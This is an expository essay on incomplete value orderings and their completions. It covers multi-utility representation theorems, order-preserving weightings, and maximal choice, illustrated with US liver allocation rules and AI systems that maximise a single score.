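# Completing an incomplete value ordering: which completions are faithful, what they add, and whether they can be avoided

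## Incomplete value orderings and what it means to complete one

A value ordering ranks outcomes by how good they are. It is incomplete if, for some pair of outcomes, it ranks neither one higher and does not rank them as equal. Completing it means extending it to rank every pair. Philosophers and economists studied incomplete orderings long before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence. They matter in AI because engineers usually build a system to maximise a single score, which ranks every pair of outcomes that it covers. The values that people want the system to serve are called its target. When the target leaves a pair unranked, the score ranks it anyway, which raises the question of how this affects the target.

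### A rule for allocating livers

In the United States, a national policy determines which patient gets a deceased donor's liver. Until February 2020, the policy allocated livers within 11 regions, and patients in some regions were sicker than those in others when they received one, according to *US Population Size and Outcomes of Adults on Liver Transplant Waiting Lists*. Sending livers farther reduces these regional differences and reaches sicker patients, but it also costs more and leaves the organ without a blood supply for longer.

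In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues (2019) compared seven families of rules by simulating their effects on US records from 2010 and 2011. In one family, every patient outside the most urgent classes gets a score equal to medical urgency minus λ times the distance to the donor's hospital, and patients with higher scores come first. Suppose one patient has an urgency of 30 and is 400 nautical miles away, and another has an urgency of 25 and is 50 nautical miles away. With λ = 0.01, their scores are 26 and 24.5, so the sicker patient comes first. With λ = 0.02, their scores are 22 and 24, so the nearer patient comes first.

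Once someone has fixed λ, the rule ranks all these patients and no hard case remains. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the study to show that the difficulty has moved to the choice of rule. For each rule, Bertsimas and colleagues recorded national results, including total deaths, variation between regions and transport distance. Policymakers can discard any rule that is no better than another on any measure and worse on at least one. Among the remaining rules, any gain on one measure means a loss on another. The researchers left the choice among these rules to the policymakers.

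Now suppose the policymakers hand the choice to an AI system. This would go beyond current practice, since *Beyond generic principles* finds that the literature on organ allocation uses AI only to predict deaths and survival and to match donors to patients. The system has to compare a rule with fewer deaths but larger regional differences with a rule that has more deaths but smaller differences. The people whose values it serves may have no answer to how many deaths a given amount of regional fairness is worth. Wang claims that even experts who agreed on everything and had no uncertainty left could regard several sets of weights as permissible and no single set as correct.

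Committees do settle on weights, but a committee that does so may have found an exchange rate that people's values already contained, or it may have supplied one. The working US lung score is consistent with either. Since 9 March 2023, the US has allocated lungs by this composite score, a weighted sum of attributes such as medical urgency, expected survival and distance. *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, by Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, who helped to design the score, reports that people typically agree on which attributes belong in such a score and that the weights are a central point of debate. For a similar liver score, *Update on continuous distribution of livers and intestines*, from OPTN, the network that runs US transplantation, invited the public to help rank the attributes.

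### Definitions

Write x ≽ y for "x is at least as good as y". A value ordering is a relation of this kind that is reflexive (everything is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z). Any two options x and y then stand in one of these relations:

- If x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not, x is strictly preferred to y, written x ≻ y. The same goes for y ≻ x, with the roles exchanged.
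- If x ≽ y and y ≽ x both hold, x and y tie. They are equally good.
- If neither holds, there is a gap between x and y.

An ordering without gaps is complete. A completion of an ordering is a complete ordering that keeps every "at least as good as" relation in the original. A completion therefore preserves ties, but it can turn a strict preference into a tie. An order-preserving completion also keeps every strict preference strict.

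A gap and a tie are easy to confuse because both can leave a person unable to say which option is better. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the difference with a runaway trolley. If it must hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, nothing a person cares about favours either outcome. If it must hit either the person's mother or a thousand strangers, two strong priorities favour opposite outcomes. They call the first state indifference and the second conflict, and in their model a forced answer does not show which state the person is in.

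Philosophers often call a pair with a gap "incommensurable", as Wang does, but the word has other uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* records that James Griffin applied it to "trumping", where any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another. Trumping need not produce a gap. If averting deaths trumped regional fairness, the rule with fewer deaths would always rank higher, and fairness would only decide between rules with equal deaths.

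### Four options and a small improvement

Suppose two utility functions, u₁ and u₂, score four options. If the options are rules for allocating livers, u₁ could measure how well each rule averts deaths, and u₂ could measure evenness between regions. The scores are invented.

| Option | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 |
| A+ | 61 | 21 |
| B | 20 | 60 |
| D | 35 | 35 |

One option is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both functions and higher on one. The four options form six pairs. A+ is better than A, and the other five pairs are gaps: A and B, A+ and B, and D with each of the other three.

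The example has gaps because it stipulates this standard of "better". One option leading on u₁ and another on u₂ is not enough to produce a gap. In Wang's illustration, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are each superior in some respect, yet nobody hesitates between them. Likewise, someone could decide that the two functions count equally and add them up. A and B would then tie at 80, and there would be no gaps.

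Neither this person nor someone whose ordering has a gap between A and B prefers either option to the other. The usual way to tell the two people apart is the small-improvement test, in which we improve A slightly, to A+, and compare it with B. If A and B were equally good, then A+, being better than A, would by transitivity also be better than B. The person who adds the scores accepts that conclusion, since A+ totals 82 and B totals 80. Under the stipulated standard, however, A+ is not better than B, because it still trails B by 39 points on u₂. A and B are therefore not equally good under that standard, and since neither is better than the other, there is a gap between them.

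The reasoning works only if the person knows about the improvement and cares about it. Someone who fails to notice one additional point on each scale might also say "no preference", even if their ordering has no gap. The test also doesn't settle what a gap is. Philosophers dispute whether the two options are incomparable, stand in a fourth relation that Ruth Chang calls parity, or are a case where "better" is vague.

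Boot notes that the philosopher Joseph Raz called the pattern a failure of transitivity. "Better than" is still transitive here, but "neither is better" is not. It holds between A+ and B, and between B and A, but not between A+ and A. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, state the condition, called negative transitivity, that rules out this pattern for anyone who chooses by a single score: if x ≻ y, then for any third option z, either x ≻ z or z ≻ y. The condition fails when x is A+, y is A and z is B. A+ ≻ A holds, but neither A+ ≻ B nor B ≻ A does, so no single score can reproduce these preferences.

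This means we can't always fill gaps neutrally by declaring a tie wherever the target has no ranking. If A ties with B, then A+ must rank above B, and if A+ ties with B, then B must rank above A, so no order-preserving completion can include both ties.

### Why a decisive agent seems to need a completion

An agent facing a menu has to choose an option, even if that option is "wait" or "ask". Benavoli and colleagues describe two ways to narrow a set of options. With a single utility function, the agent keeps the highest-scoring options, usually just one. With several functions, it keeps every option that no other option beats on all of them. Applied to the table, the second procedure discards A and keeps A+, B and D. The target provides no further basis for choosing among these three, but the agent still has to pick one.

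Giving every option a single score leaves no gaps in the ordering, because any two real numbers can be compared. Conversely, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) notes that every total order on a finite set of items corresponds to a utility function that gives higher numbers to preferred items. So maximising one score is much the same as having a complete ranking, at least when there are finitely many options. Representation theorems extend results of this kind to incomplete orderings by using a set of utility functions instead of one.

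Much current practice takes the first half of this for granted. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns from those comparisons to give each output a single score, and the original model is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) say in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such reward functions assume, among other things, complete preferences. Wang finds the same structure in self-driving cars, whose planners combine safety, comfort, progress and energy use into one weighted sum and choose the trajectory with the best score. Engineers tune the weights until the car drives reliably, and according to Wang, nobody claims that the weights express a defensible ethical judgement about risk.

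Designers can therefore use a score without believing that their values are complete, since they may only need a decision. An agent can decide without ranking the options, for example by tossing a coin between A+ and B or taking whichever comes first in the list. Wang distinguishes picking an option arbitrarily from resolving a choice, which means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. A coin toss ends the choice without producing any preference, so the agent only seems to need a completion.

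Language models also do not always rank a pair when nothing supports a ranking. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of stated preferences and asked them to compare a pair that those preferences left unranked. When they could answer freely, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B reliably reported that the pair was incomparable. Claude-4.5-S almost never did, and with 150 stated comparisons it never did (0%). These experiments test reasoning about preferences given in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about how a model would choose on someone's behalf. They do show that some models tend to fill in missing comparisons and others mostly do not.

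### What "distorting the target" can mean

People who worry about completion often say it distorts the target. They can mean at least three things by this, and people on both sides of the debate tend to switch between these meanings.

The simplest objection to a ranking is that it reverses a comparison the target makes. For example, a score of u₁ minus twice u₂ gives A 20 points and A+ 19, so it ranks the worse option higher. That ranking is not a completion, because it drops a comparison instead of extending the ordering. Flattening is a milder fault of the same kind. A score that measured only the distance between u₁ and u₂ would give both A and A+ 40 points, so it would tie them even though A+ is better.

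A ranking can also add a comparison that the target does not make. For example, any ranking that puts A+ above B, puts B above A+, or ties them does this. Every completion of an ordering with gaps adds comparisons, because completing it means filling those gaps. For the four options, 31 different complete rankings keep A+ above A (12 of them without ties), and nothing in the target favours one over another.

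The remaining complaint is that the agent's way of choosing may skew which of the permitted outcomes come about. Adding u₁ and u₂ puts A+ first with 82 and D last with 70. Ranking the options by their lower score puts D first with 35, ahead of A+ with 21. Both rankings keep A+ above A, but an agent that follows the sum will always choose A+ from this menu, while one that follows the lower score will always choose D. In liver policy, a difference like this would lead to quite different outcomes for a country.

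Skewed outcomes can occur without added comparisons, and vice versa. An agent that always takes the first undominated option in a list doesn't rank the undominated options against each other, but if the lists happen to put options like A+ first, it will mostly choose those. A system may also rank A+ above B but never face a choice between them, so the added comparison has no observable effect.

### Three views of completion

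Some hold that any order-preserving completion is acceptable, because it agrees with the incomplete ordering wherever that ordering ranks the options. Others hold that every completion adds a value judgement, which somebody has to make and defend. Still others hold that an agent can avoid completion by choosing an undominated option, one to which no available option is strictly preferred, and leaving the gaps open.

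Nobody in this dispute defends completions that reverse existing rankings. Defenders of order-preserving completions can grant that these add comparisons, but they deny that adding one misrepresents a target that left the pair unranked. Their critics answer that "no ranking" was part of the target, so a system that treats A+ as better than B gets something wrong even if choosing A+ is permissible. The strength of this objection depends on what gaps are, and on whether people's values contain many of them or only seem to because people are unsure.

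Whether an agent can avoid completing the ordering is a separate question. An agent may leave a gap open in each choice, yet still have to act over a long run of choices as if it had closed the gap. Otherwise, it could swap A+ for B and later B for A, ending with A, which is worse than A+, even though neither swap went against the target. A powerful optimiser that searches millions of options might also end up mostly comparing pairs that the target leaves unranked. Whatever fills the gaps, such as a weight or a coin flip, would then determine almost entirely what it chooses.

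## Sets of utility functions and the completions that preserve an ordering

In the four-option example, one option is at least as good as another when it scores at least as high on both u₁ and u₂. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. In general, a set U of utility functions represents a value ordering if, for all options x and y,

x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Two options x and y tie if every function gives them equal scores, and there is a gap between them if one function scores x higher and another scores y higher. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, suggests reading the formula as a unanimity rule among several people who each have complete preferences. The ordering then contains only the comparisons they all agree on.

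Every value ordering has a representation of this kind. Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, credit this result to Özgür Evren and Efe Ok. One short proof gives each option z a function that assigns 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x ≽ y, then by transitivity every function that assigns 1 to y also assigns 1 to x. If x is not at least as good as y, then the function for y assigns 1 to y and 0 to x.

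For the four options, this construction yields four functions. The one for A gives 1 to A and A+, and each of the others gives 1 to only one option. Together they reproduce the same ranking and gaps as u₁ and u₂, although none of them measures deaths or regional evenness. So we can learn little about a target from the fact that a representation exists. To get functions whose sizes mean something, economists usually look at preferences over lotteries.

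### From one function to a set

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility assumes that people can rank every pair of lotteries. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes both men as calling it "very dubious" whether this assumption is an appropriate idealisation. They also mentioned replacing the single utility number with a list of numbers, but did not develop the idea.

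Aumann (1962) developed the first systematic theory without the completeness assumption in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought all the axioms of expected utility describe real people badly, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to choose. He looked for one function that gives a higher number to whatever is strictly preferred. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated, though true when finitely many linear functions define the ordering.

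A single function of this kind completes the ordering, and nobody can recover the gaps from it. Later economists therefore looked for sets of functions that describe the whole ordering, including its gaps. According to McCarthy and colleagues, Truman Bewley's 1986 work is perhaps the earliest explicit example in decision theory. Bewley studied people who are unsure how likely events are, so his sets contain probability distributions. Ok introduced the general concept in 2002, and in 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok proved the central theorem for people whose beliefs are settled but whose tastes are incomplete.

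### The theorem for lotteries

A lottery gives each outcome a probability. An even lottery over A and B has an expected score of (60 + 20)/2 = 40 on u₁ and also 40 on u₂, so we can write it as (40, 40). If p and r are lotteries and α is a probability, then αp + (1 − α)r is the lottery that runs p with probability α and r otherwise. The theorem requires a reflexive and transitive ordering of lotteries that meets two further conditions:

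- **Independence:** p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- **Continuity:** if one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p ≽ q.

To see the appeal of independence, suppose someone must choose between p and q, but there is a 30% chance that r will happen whatever they choose. That chance gives them no reason to change their ranking of p and q. McCarthy and colleagues point out that independence is reasonable only for some kinds of mixing. Few people's preferences satisfy it when the mixtures are of coffee, milk and sugar in different proportions.

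Continuity prevents one value from trumping another. Suppose u₁ trumps u₂, and compare a lottery worth (α, 0) with an option worth (0, 5). The lottery is better whenever α is above zero and worse when α = 0. A person who accepts trumping can satisfy independence, but no set of ordinary utility functions represents their preferences over lotteries.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed that an ordering of lotteries meets both conditions exactly when some set U of continuous utility functions represents it. This means that p ≽ q if and only if every u in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q. Their theorem covers any compact metric space of outcomes, which includes every finite list.

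### Improvements as a cone

The proof treats lotteries as points in space. If p ≽ q, the move from q to p is called an improvement, even when the two lotteries only tie. Independence implies that the same move is an improvement from any other starting point, and so is any longer or shorter move in the same direction. Transitivity implies that two improvements made one after the other add up to an improvement. The improvements therefore form a convex cone, a set that contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. Continuity makes the cone closed, meaning that it contains its boundary.

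In the example, we can draw this cone using the two scores alone. It is the upper right quarter of the plane, made up of all moves (a, b) in which neither a nor b is negative. The move from A to A+ is (1, 1), which is inside the cone. The move from B to A+ is (41, −39), and there is a gap between B and A+ because both this move and its reverse, (−41, 39), are outside the cone.

The moves that raise a linear utility function or leave it unchanged form a half-space. By the separating hyperplane theorem, any point outside a closed convex cone also lies outside some half-space that contains the cone. So for every move that is not an improvement, some linear utility function decreases under that move but under no improvement. These functions together make up U, and the intersection of their half-spaces is exactly the original cone. For the move (41, −39), u₂ is one such function. Another puts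 a quarter of the weight on u₁ and the rest on u₂, which gives the move a value of 10.25 − 29.25 = −19.

Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, proves a related theorem for people whose beliefs and tastes may both be incomplete. If completeness is restored, the cone widens to fill a half-space and the set of functions shrinks to one. Completing an ordering of lotteries while keeping independence and continuity therefore means choosing one half-space that contains the cone. When the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, each possible half-space corresponds to a weighting, and has the form wa + (1 − w)b ≥ 0 with w anywhere from 0 to 1.

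### Infinitely many outcomes

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok asked whether a weaker form of continuity would be enough to guarantee a representation by linear functions. McCarthy and colleagues answer much of this question using a condition called mixture continuity. It requires y to be at least as good as z if every mixture of y with x is strictly better than z, however small the share of x. Any ordering with a representation by linear functions satisfies this condition, and the question is whether the condition and independence together guarantee such a representation.

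Whether independence and mixture continuity guarantee a representation depends on the dimension of the space, which is the number of independent directions in which lotteries can differ. Lotteries over four options have three dimensions, because the four probabilities must add up to one. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the two conditions suffice whenever the dimension is finite or countably infinite. They also show that every space of uncountable dimension, such as the lotteries over all amounts of money between £0 and £100, has an ordering that satisfies both conditions but has no representation.

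Mixture continuity can fail to guarantee a representation because it constrains the ordering only along straight lines. In a space of uncountable dimension, a cone can contain the endpoints of every open line segment within it and still not be closed. Some point outside such a cone lies in every half-space that contains the cone, so no utility function can exclude it. Leonetti similarly proves that, for lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes, a somewhat stronger continuity condition than McCarthy and colleagues use guarantees a representation if the set of all outcomes is countable, but not if it is uncountable. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem avoids the problem by using an even stronger continuity condition.

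McCarthy and colleagues also recover the representation in large spaces by adding the assumption that there is a countable list of improvements such that every improvement is at most finitely many times larger than one on the list. For someone comparing a finite number of liver policies, independence and mixture continuity are sufficient on their own.

### What the ordering fixes about its functions

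When preferences over lotteries are complete, the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Incomplete preferences are represented by a set of utility functions, and different sets can represent the same ordering. Leonetti proves a version of a uniqueness theorem that goes back to Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, as do McCarthy and colleagues. Two sets represent the same ordering exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone after all constant functions are included in each set. The cone consists of every function that can be made by multiplying members of the set by non-negative numbers, adding them and taking limits.

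The set {u₁, u₂} therefore represents the same ordering as {u₁, u₂, (u₁ + u₂)/2}, since the extra function is already in the cone. It also represents the same ordering as {10u₁, u₂}, but this rescaling affects any completion described as "counting both functions equally". Adding u₁ and u₂ gives A and B 80 points each, so they tie. Adding 10u₁ and u₂ gives A 620 points and B 260. The ordering doesn't contain a common unit for the two functions, so it doesn't determine which sum weights them equally. Anyone who wants to give averted deaths and regional evenness equal weight first has to decide how large a change in one matches a given change in the other.

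The theorem also shows how much information comes from lotteries. The functions 2u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂ rank A+ above A and leave the other five pairs unranked, as u₁ and u₂ do. But they generate a narrower cone of functions, so they rank more pairs of lotteries. For example, a lottery with a 35% chance of A and a 65% chance of B is worth (34, 46), and D is worth (35, 35). u₁ and u₂ leave the lottery and D unranked. The other two functions rank the lottery above D, because it scores 114 and 126 while D scores 105 on both. Someone who asked only about the four options could not tell which pair of functions matched the target.

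### Which weightings keep every strict preference

With finitely many functions, a weighted sum gives an order-preserving completion if every weight is positive. If x ≻ y, every function scores x at least as high as y, and at least one scores it higher. Multiplying by positive weights preserves these inequalities, so x has the higher total. If x and y tie, all their scores are equal and so are their totals.

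A zero weight can lose a strict preference. An option worth (60, 30) under u₁ and u₂ is better than one worth (60, 20), but a weighting that uses only u₁ gives both 60 points, so an agent that maximised it might choose the worse one. This fault can be hard to notice, because among the four options u₁ alone still ranks A+ above A, by 61 to 60. However, u₁ ties D, worth (35, 35), with a lottery that has a 37.5% chance of A and a 62.5% chance of B, even though the lottery is better, at (35, 45).

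A weighting with some zero weights can still preserve the ordering if the set contains a redundant function. In the set {u₁, u₂, (u₁ + u₂)/2}, we can put all the weight on the third function, because that is the same as giving u₁ and u₂ half each. For lotteries over a finite list, any completion that satisfies independence and continuity is a weighting with no negative weights, and if it preserves the ordering, we can write it with all its weights positive. Other completions, such as cautious ones that value an option by its worst assessment, generally violate independence.

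In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) studies a different standard, under which x is strictly preferred to y only if x scores higher on every function. A weighting can then give one function zero weight without losing a strict preference. However, (60, 30) is no longer better than (60, 20), because the two are equal on u₁. Evren accepts this as a normative disadvantage and defends the approach mainly because it makes choices easier to calculate.

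### Scores that rise with every strict preference

The sum of u₁ and u₂ is an example of a Richter–Peleg function, named after the economists Marcel Richter and Bezalel Peleg. Such a function scores an option at least as high as any option it is at least as good as, and higher than any option it is strictly preferred to. The function doesn't have to be a weighting, or even linear. An agent that maximises such a function always chooses an undominated option, because any available option strictly preferred to its choice would have scored higher.

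As Andrikopoulos (2020) explains in *Characterization of the existence of semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations*, when x scores at least as high as y on a single function of this kind, we learn only that y is not strictly preferred to x. The sum gives A+ 82 points, A 80 and D 70. The target prefers A+ to A but leaves A+ and D unranked, and we can't tell this from the scores alone.

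A set of functions can describe the ordering fully even if every member is a Richter–Peleg function. In the example, u₁ and u₂ can be replaced with all the weightings in which w lies strictly between 0 and 1. Each weighting keeps every strict preference, and together they represent the same ordering, because an option that scores at least as high under all these weights must also do so in the limits w = 0 and w = 1. Gorno (2017), in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem*, proves that the functions in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem can always be chosen to be Richter–Peleg functions.

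The new set leaves out its endpoints because adding them would bring back the functions that lose strict preferences. Evren proves that if an ordering of lotteries is incomplete and has some strict preferences, no compact set of strictly increasing functions can represent it (a compact set is, roughly, one that is bounded and includes its own limits). A designer who searches over a range of weights that includes its endpoints will therefore usually include some that fail the test.

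In spaces of uncountable dimension, an ordering may have no order-preserving completion given by a single score. McCarthy and colleagues construct an ordering that has a multi-utility representation but no strictly increasing real-valued function, linear or otherwise, because it contains a chain of ever worse options too long to fit among the real numbers. They also show that if the dimension is countable, any ordering with a representation by linear functions has a strictly increasing linear function.

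### An option that no weighting chooses

Suppose an agent has to choose from A, B and D, and weights u₁ by w and u₂ by 1 − w. Then A scores 60w + 20(1 − w) = 20 + 40w, B scores 60 − 40w, and D scores 35 whatever w is.

| w | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | 35 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 30 | 35 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 35 |

The scores of A and B always add up to 80, so the higher of the two is at least 40. An agent that maximises a weighting of u₁ and u₂ will never choose D from this menu, whatever the weight. But D is undominated, since it beats A on u₂ and B on u₁, so the target gives no reason to reject it in favour of either.

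D loses because some lotteries over A and B are better than it on both functions. An even lottery, worth (40, 40), is one example, and so is any lottery that gives A a chance between 37.5% and 62.5%. If D were worth (45, 45), no lottery over A and B would beat it, and it would come first when w = 0.5. Evren describes the same pattern in general terms, with three lotteries, no two of which are ranked, and an even mixture of two that is better than the third. He also discusses a stricter standard of rational choice, under which nobody should choose the third.

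When lotteries over a finite menu are available as options, every undominated lottery is best under some weighting. Evren credits Aumann with showing that every such lottery maximises some strictly increasing function. D is dominated once the agent can randomise, so it is not a counterexample. The result can fail for sets with curved boundaries. Suppose the available scores are all points (a, b) with a² + b² ≤ 100² and neither score negative. The point (100, 0) is undominated, because no other point has as much of the first score. But any positive weight on the second score makes some other point better, so only the weighting that ignores the second score selects (100, 0).

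Whether passing over D is a mistake depends partly on whether the agent can randomise. If it can't, neither A nor B is an improvement on D. Even if it can, the claim that the lottery is better depends on judging lotteries by their expected scores. A government that tossed a coin between two liver policies would end up with either A, where u₂ is 20, or B, where u₁ is 20, and never with (40, 40). People who want a tolerable level on both measures may prefer D to the coin toss, and they would then reject the multi-utility representation of their preferences over lotteries.

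### Total orders and what they share

A value ordering can also be completed without utility functions. In 1930, Edward Szpilrajn published a proof that every partial order extends to a total order. A partial order is a value ordering in which no two different options tie, and a total order also has no gaps. For a finite list, we can build the extension by settling one gap either way, adding any comparisons that transitivity then requires, and repeating until no gaps remain. If we put A above B, for instance, then A+ must also go above B. For infinite sets, the proof needs a form of the axiom of choice, so it shows that an extension exists but not how to find one.

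The theorem does not ensure that the extension respects independence. Suppose someone ranks D above both A and B. Since D is above A, independence puts an even lottery over D and B above an even lottery over A and B. Since D is above B, independence also puts D above the even lottery over D and B. By transitivity, D is then above the even lottery over A and B. But that lottery is worth (40, 40), so the original ordering ranks it above D. The person has to give up independence or reverse that original preference.

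This rules out a good many of the rankings that look acceptable at first. The four options have 12 tie-free rankings that keep A+ above A. Weightings produce six of them:

| Weight on u₁ | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.35 | B, D, A+, A |
| 0.35 to 0.375 | B, A+, D, A |
| 0.375 to 0.4875 | B, A+, A, D |
| 0.4875 to 0.5 | A+, B, A, D |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | A+, A, B, D |
| 0.625 to 1 | A+, A, D, B |

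At the values where one range meets the next, two options tie. Five of the other six rankings put D above both A and B, so they fail for the reason just given. The sixth ranks A+ first, then B, D and A. Given independence, this implies that a one-third chance of A+ and a two-thirds chance of D is better than a one-third chance of B and a two-thirds chance of A. But the second lottery's expected score is three points higher on both functions. All 12 rankings are order-preserving if the target covers only the four options. If it also covers lotteries, and independence holds, only the six in the table are.

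An extension can also satisfy independence but break continuity, as when it ranks options by u₁ and uses u₂ only to break ties. This ranking keeps every strict preference, including the one between (60, 30) and (60, 20) that u₁ alone would lose, but no gain in u₂ can make up for any loss in u₁. If u₁ and u₂ can each take any real value, no single real-valued score reproduces the ranking. Each value of u₁ would need its own interval of scores to fit the different values of u₂, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different rational number, but there are too few rational numbers to give one to each value of u₁. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, infers from Szpilrajn's theorem that at least one utility function can represent any incomplete preference. For a finite list, this holds in the limited sense that some score agrees with every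 existing ranking, but for infinite sets the theorem does not guarantee such a score.

In 1941, Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller added that a partial order consists of exactly the comparisons that all its total extensions share. If the order ranks x above y, so does every extension, but if there is a gap between x and y, some extension puts x first and another puts y first. As Bosi and colleagues note, a finite partial order and the set of all its total extensions therefore determine each other.

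A few extensions are often enough to recover the whole ordering. With w = 0.9, the four options rank A+, A, D, B, and with w = 0.1, they rank B, D, A+, A. The two rankings agree only that A+ is above A, which is the only comparison in the target. Either ranking alone contains that comparison and five added by the weighting, with no indication of which is which.

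## The view that any order-preserving completion will do

Twelve tie-free rankings of the four options keep A+ above A, and an AI system that follows a single ranking has to use one of these or a ranking with ties. On the most permissive view of completion, any ranking will do as long as it preserves every strict preference and every tie in the target.

### The no-complaint argument

The first premise of the argument is that a choice goes against the target only if a better option was available. The second is that an order-preserving completion always puts an undominated option first, because any better option would have ranked higher. So an agent that chooses the top-ranked option never goes against the target.

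Suppose the menu contains A, B and D. A completion that leans towards u₁ picks A, and one that leans towards u₂ picks B. One that ranks these options by their lower score picks D, whose lower score is 35, compared with 20 for A and B. B is not better than A, since it trails by 40 points on u₁, though someone who hoped for B may be disappointed to get A. If we add A+ to the menu, six of the 12 tie-free rankings put A+ first, three put B first and three put D first. None puts A first, because A+ is better than A, while no other option has a better alternative on the menu.

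The same holds for any finite menu. Every undominated option comes first under some order-preserving completion, because we can move it, along with anything it ties with, above the rest of the menu without contradicting the target. So together, these completions select exactly the undominated options. Two designers who choose different completions may get different results, but the target permits both.

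### Maximal and optimal choice

A critic could reject the first premise and require the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, calls such an option optimal. An option is maximal, or undominated, if no available option is better than it. When the target ranks every pair, the two standards allow the same choices. On the menu of A, B and D, all three options are maximal and none is optimal, so requiring optimality would rule out every choice.

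Sen illustrates the difference with Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old story that starves because it can't decide between two haystacks. If the haystacks are equally good, both are optimal and the donkey can eat either. If the ordering has a gap between them, neither is optimal, but both are maximal, and both are better than starving. The donkey therefore has good reason to eat from one of them, even though it has no reason to prefer that one.

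Sen calls the donkey's predicament "decisional inescapability", meaning that an agent may have to choose before it has finished judging the options, or when it can't finish. Refusing to choose also has an outcome. Suppose an old rule worth (10, 10) stays in force if an AI system declines to select a liver rule. A, B and D are all better on both scores, so refusing is the only response that goes against the target.

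Maximal choice can be too permissive if people have stated only some of their comparisons. Suppose someone tells us that A+ is better than A and that A ties with a fifth option, C, but has never compared A+ with C. C is undominated by their stated comparisons, yet every order-preserving completion ranks A+ above C because it must keep C level with A. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rational preferences need be neither complete nor transitive, and proposes a rule called Strong Maximality for choosing with them. He requires only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons that includes a strict preference. Suzumura showed in 1976 that this condition holds exactly when an order-preserving completion exists, so any preferences that meet Bradley's standard have one.

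### Selecting without a reason to prefer

An agent that follows a completion ranking A above B seems to treat A as better. Defenders of the permissive view deny this, and they can appeal to the distinction between picking and choosing that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). According to the definition Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and pick when there are no such differences. Sunstein thinks that people pick all the time, including in shops and the voting booth, and that government officials sometimes should.

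In a later essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a bowl of apparently identical candies. Someone who may take only one, and prefers one to none, has no reason to take any particular candy but can still take one. She calls such decisions "small" because the person's preferences are symmetrical, but adds that small decisions need not be trivial.

Her examples involve ties, so defenders have to extend the idea to gaps. In a tie, wrapping a coin with one of the candies would give someone a reason to take that candy, whereas in a gap, improving A to A+ gives no sufficient reason to take it over B. But in both cases the person's reasons leave more than one option open, and *The Concept of Picking* defines picking broadly enough to cover both. When reasons fail to single out an option, the agent has to fall back on some causal process unrelated to reasons, and the paper argues that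 picking can be just as desirable as choosing in the right circumstances.

Defenders can say that a completion is one such process. The machine takes whichever undominated option has the highest score, much as a person might take whichever candy is nearest. The scores rule out dominated options, as they should, and the differences among the remaining scores serve only to get a decision made. On this reading, "A scores higher than B" describes how the machine selects an option, not the value of A and B.

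### Weights tuned for performance

The weights in a self-driving car's cost function work in much this way. Engineers tune them for reliability by running test scenarios, and don't offer them as ethical judgements. According to Wang, much of the research examines how sensitive the planner is to the weights and looks for ranges that keep it reliable in different driving conditions.

Suppose tests of this kind approved any weight on u₁ from 0.4 to 0.6. At 0.4, B wins the four-option example, with 44 points against 37 for A+. At 0.6, A+ wins, with 45 points against 36 for B. An engineer who chooses 0.6 can say that the system needed some number and that this one passed the tests, without having to argue that A+ is better than B.

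Wang adds that people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without requiring it to recognise gaps, and that it would be a double standard to fault AI systems merely for lacking this ability. But he thinks the resulting problems are more serious with AI, because AI systems are often more general and people supervise them less closely.

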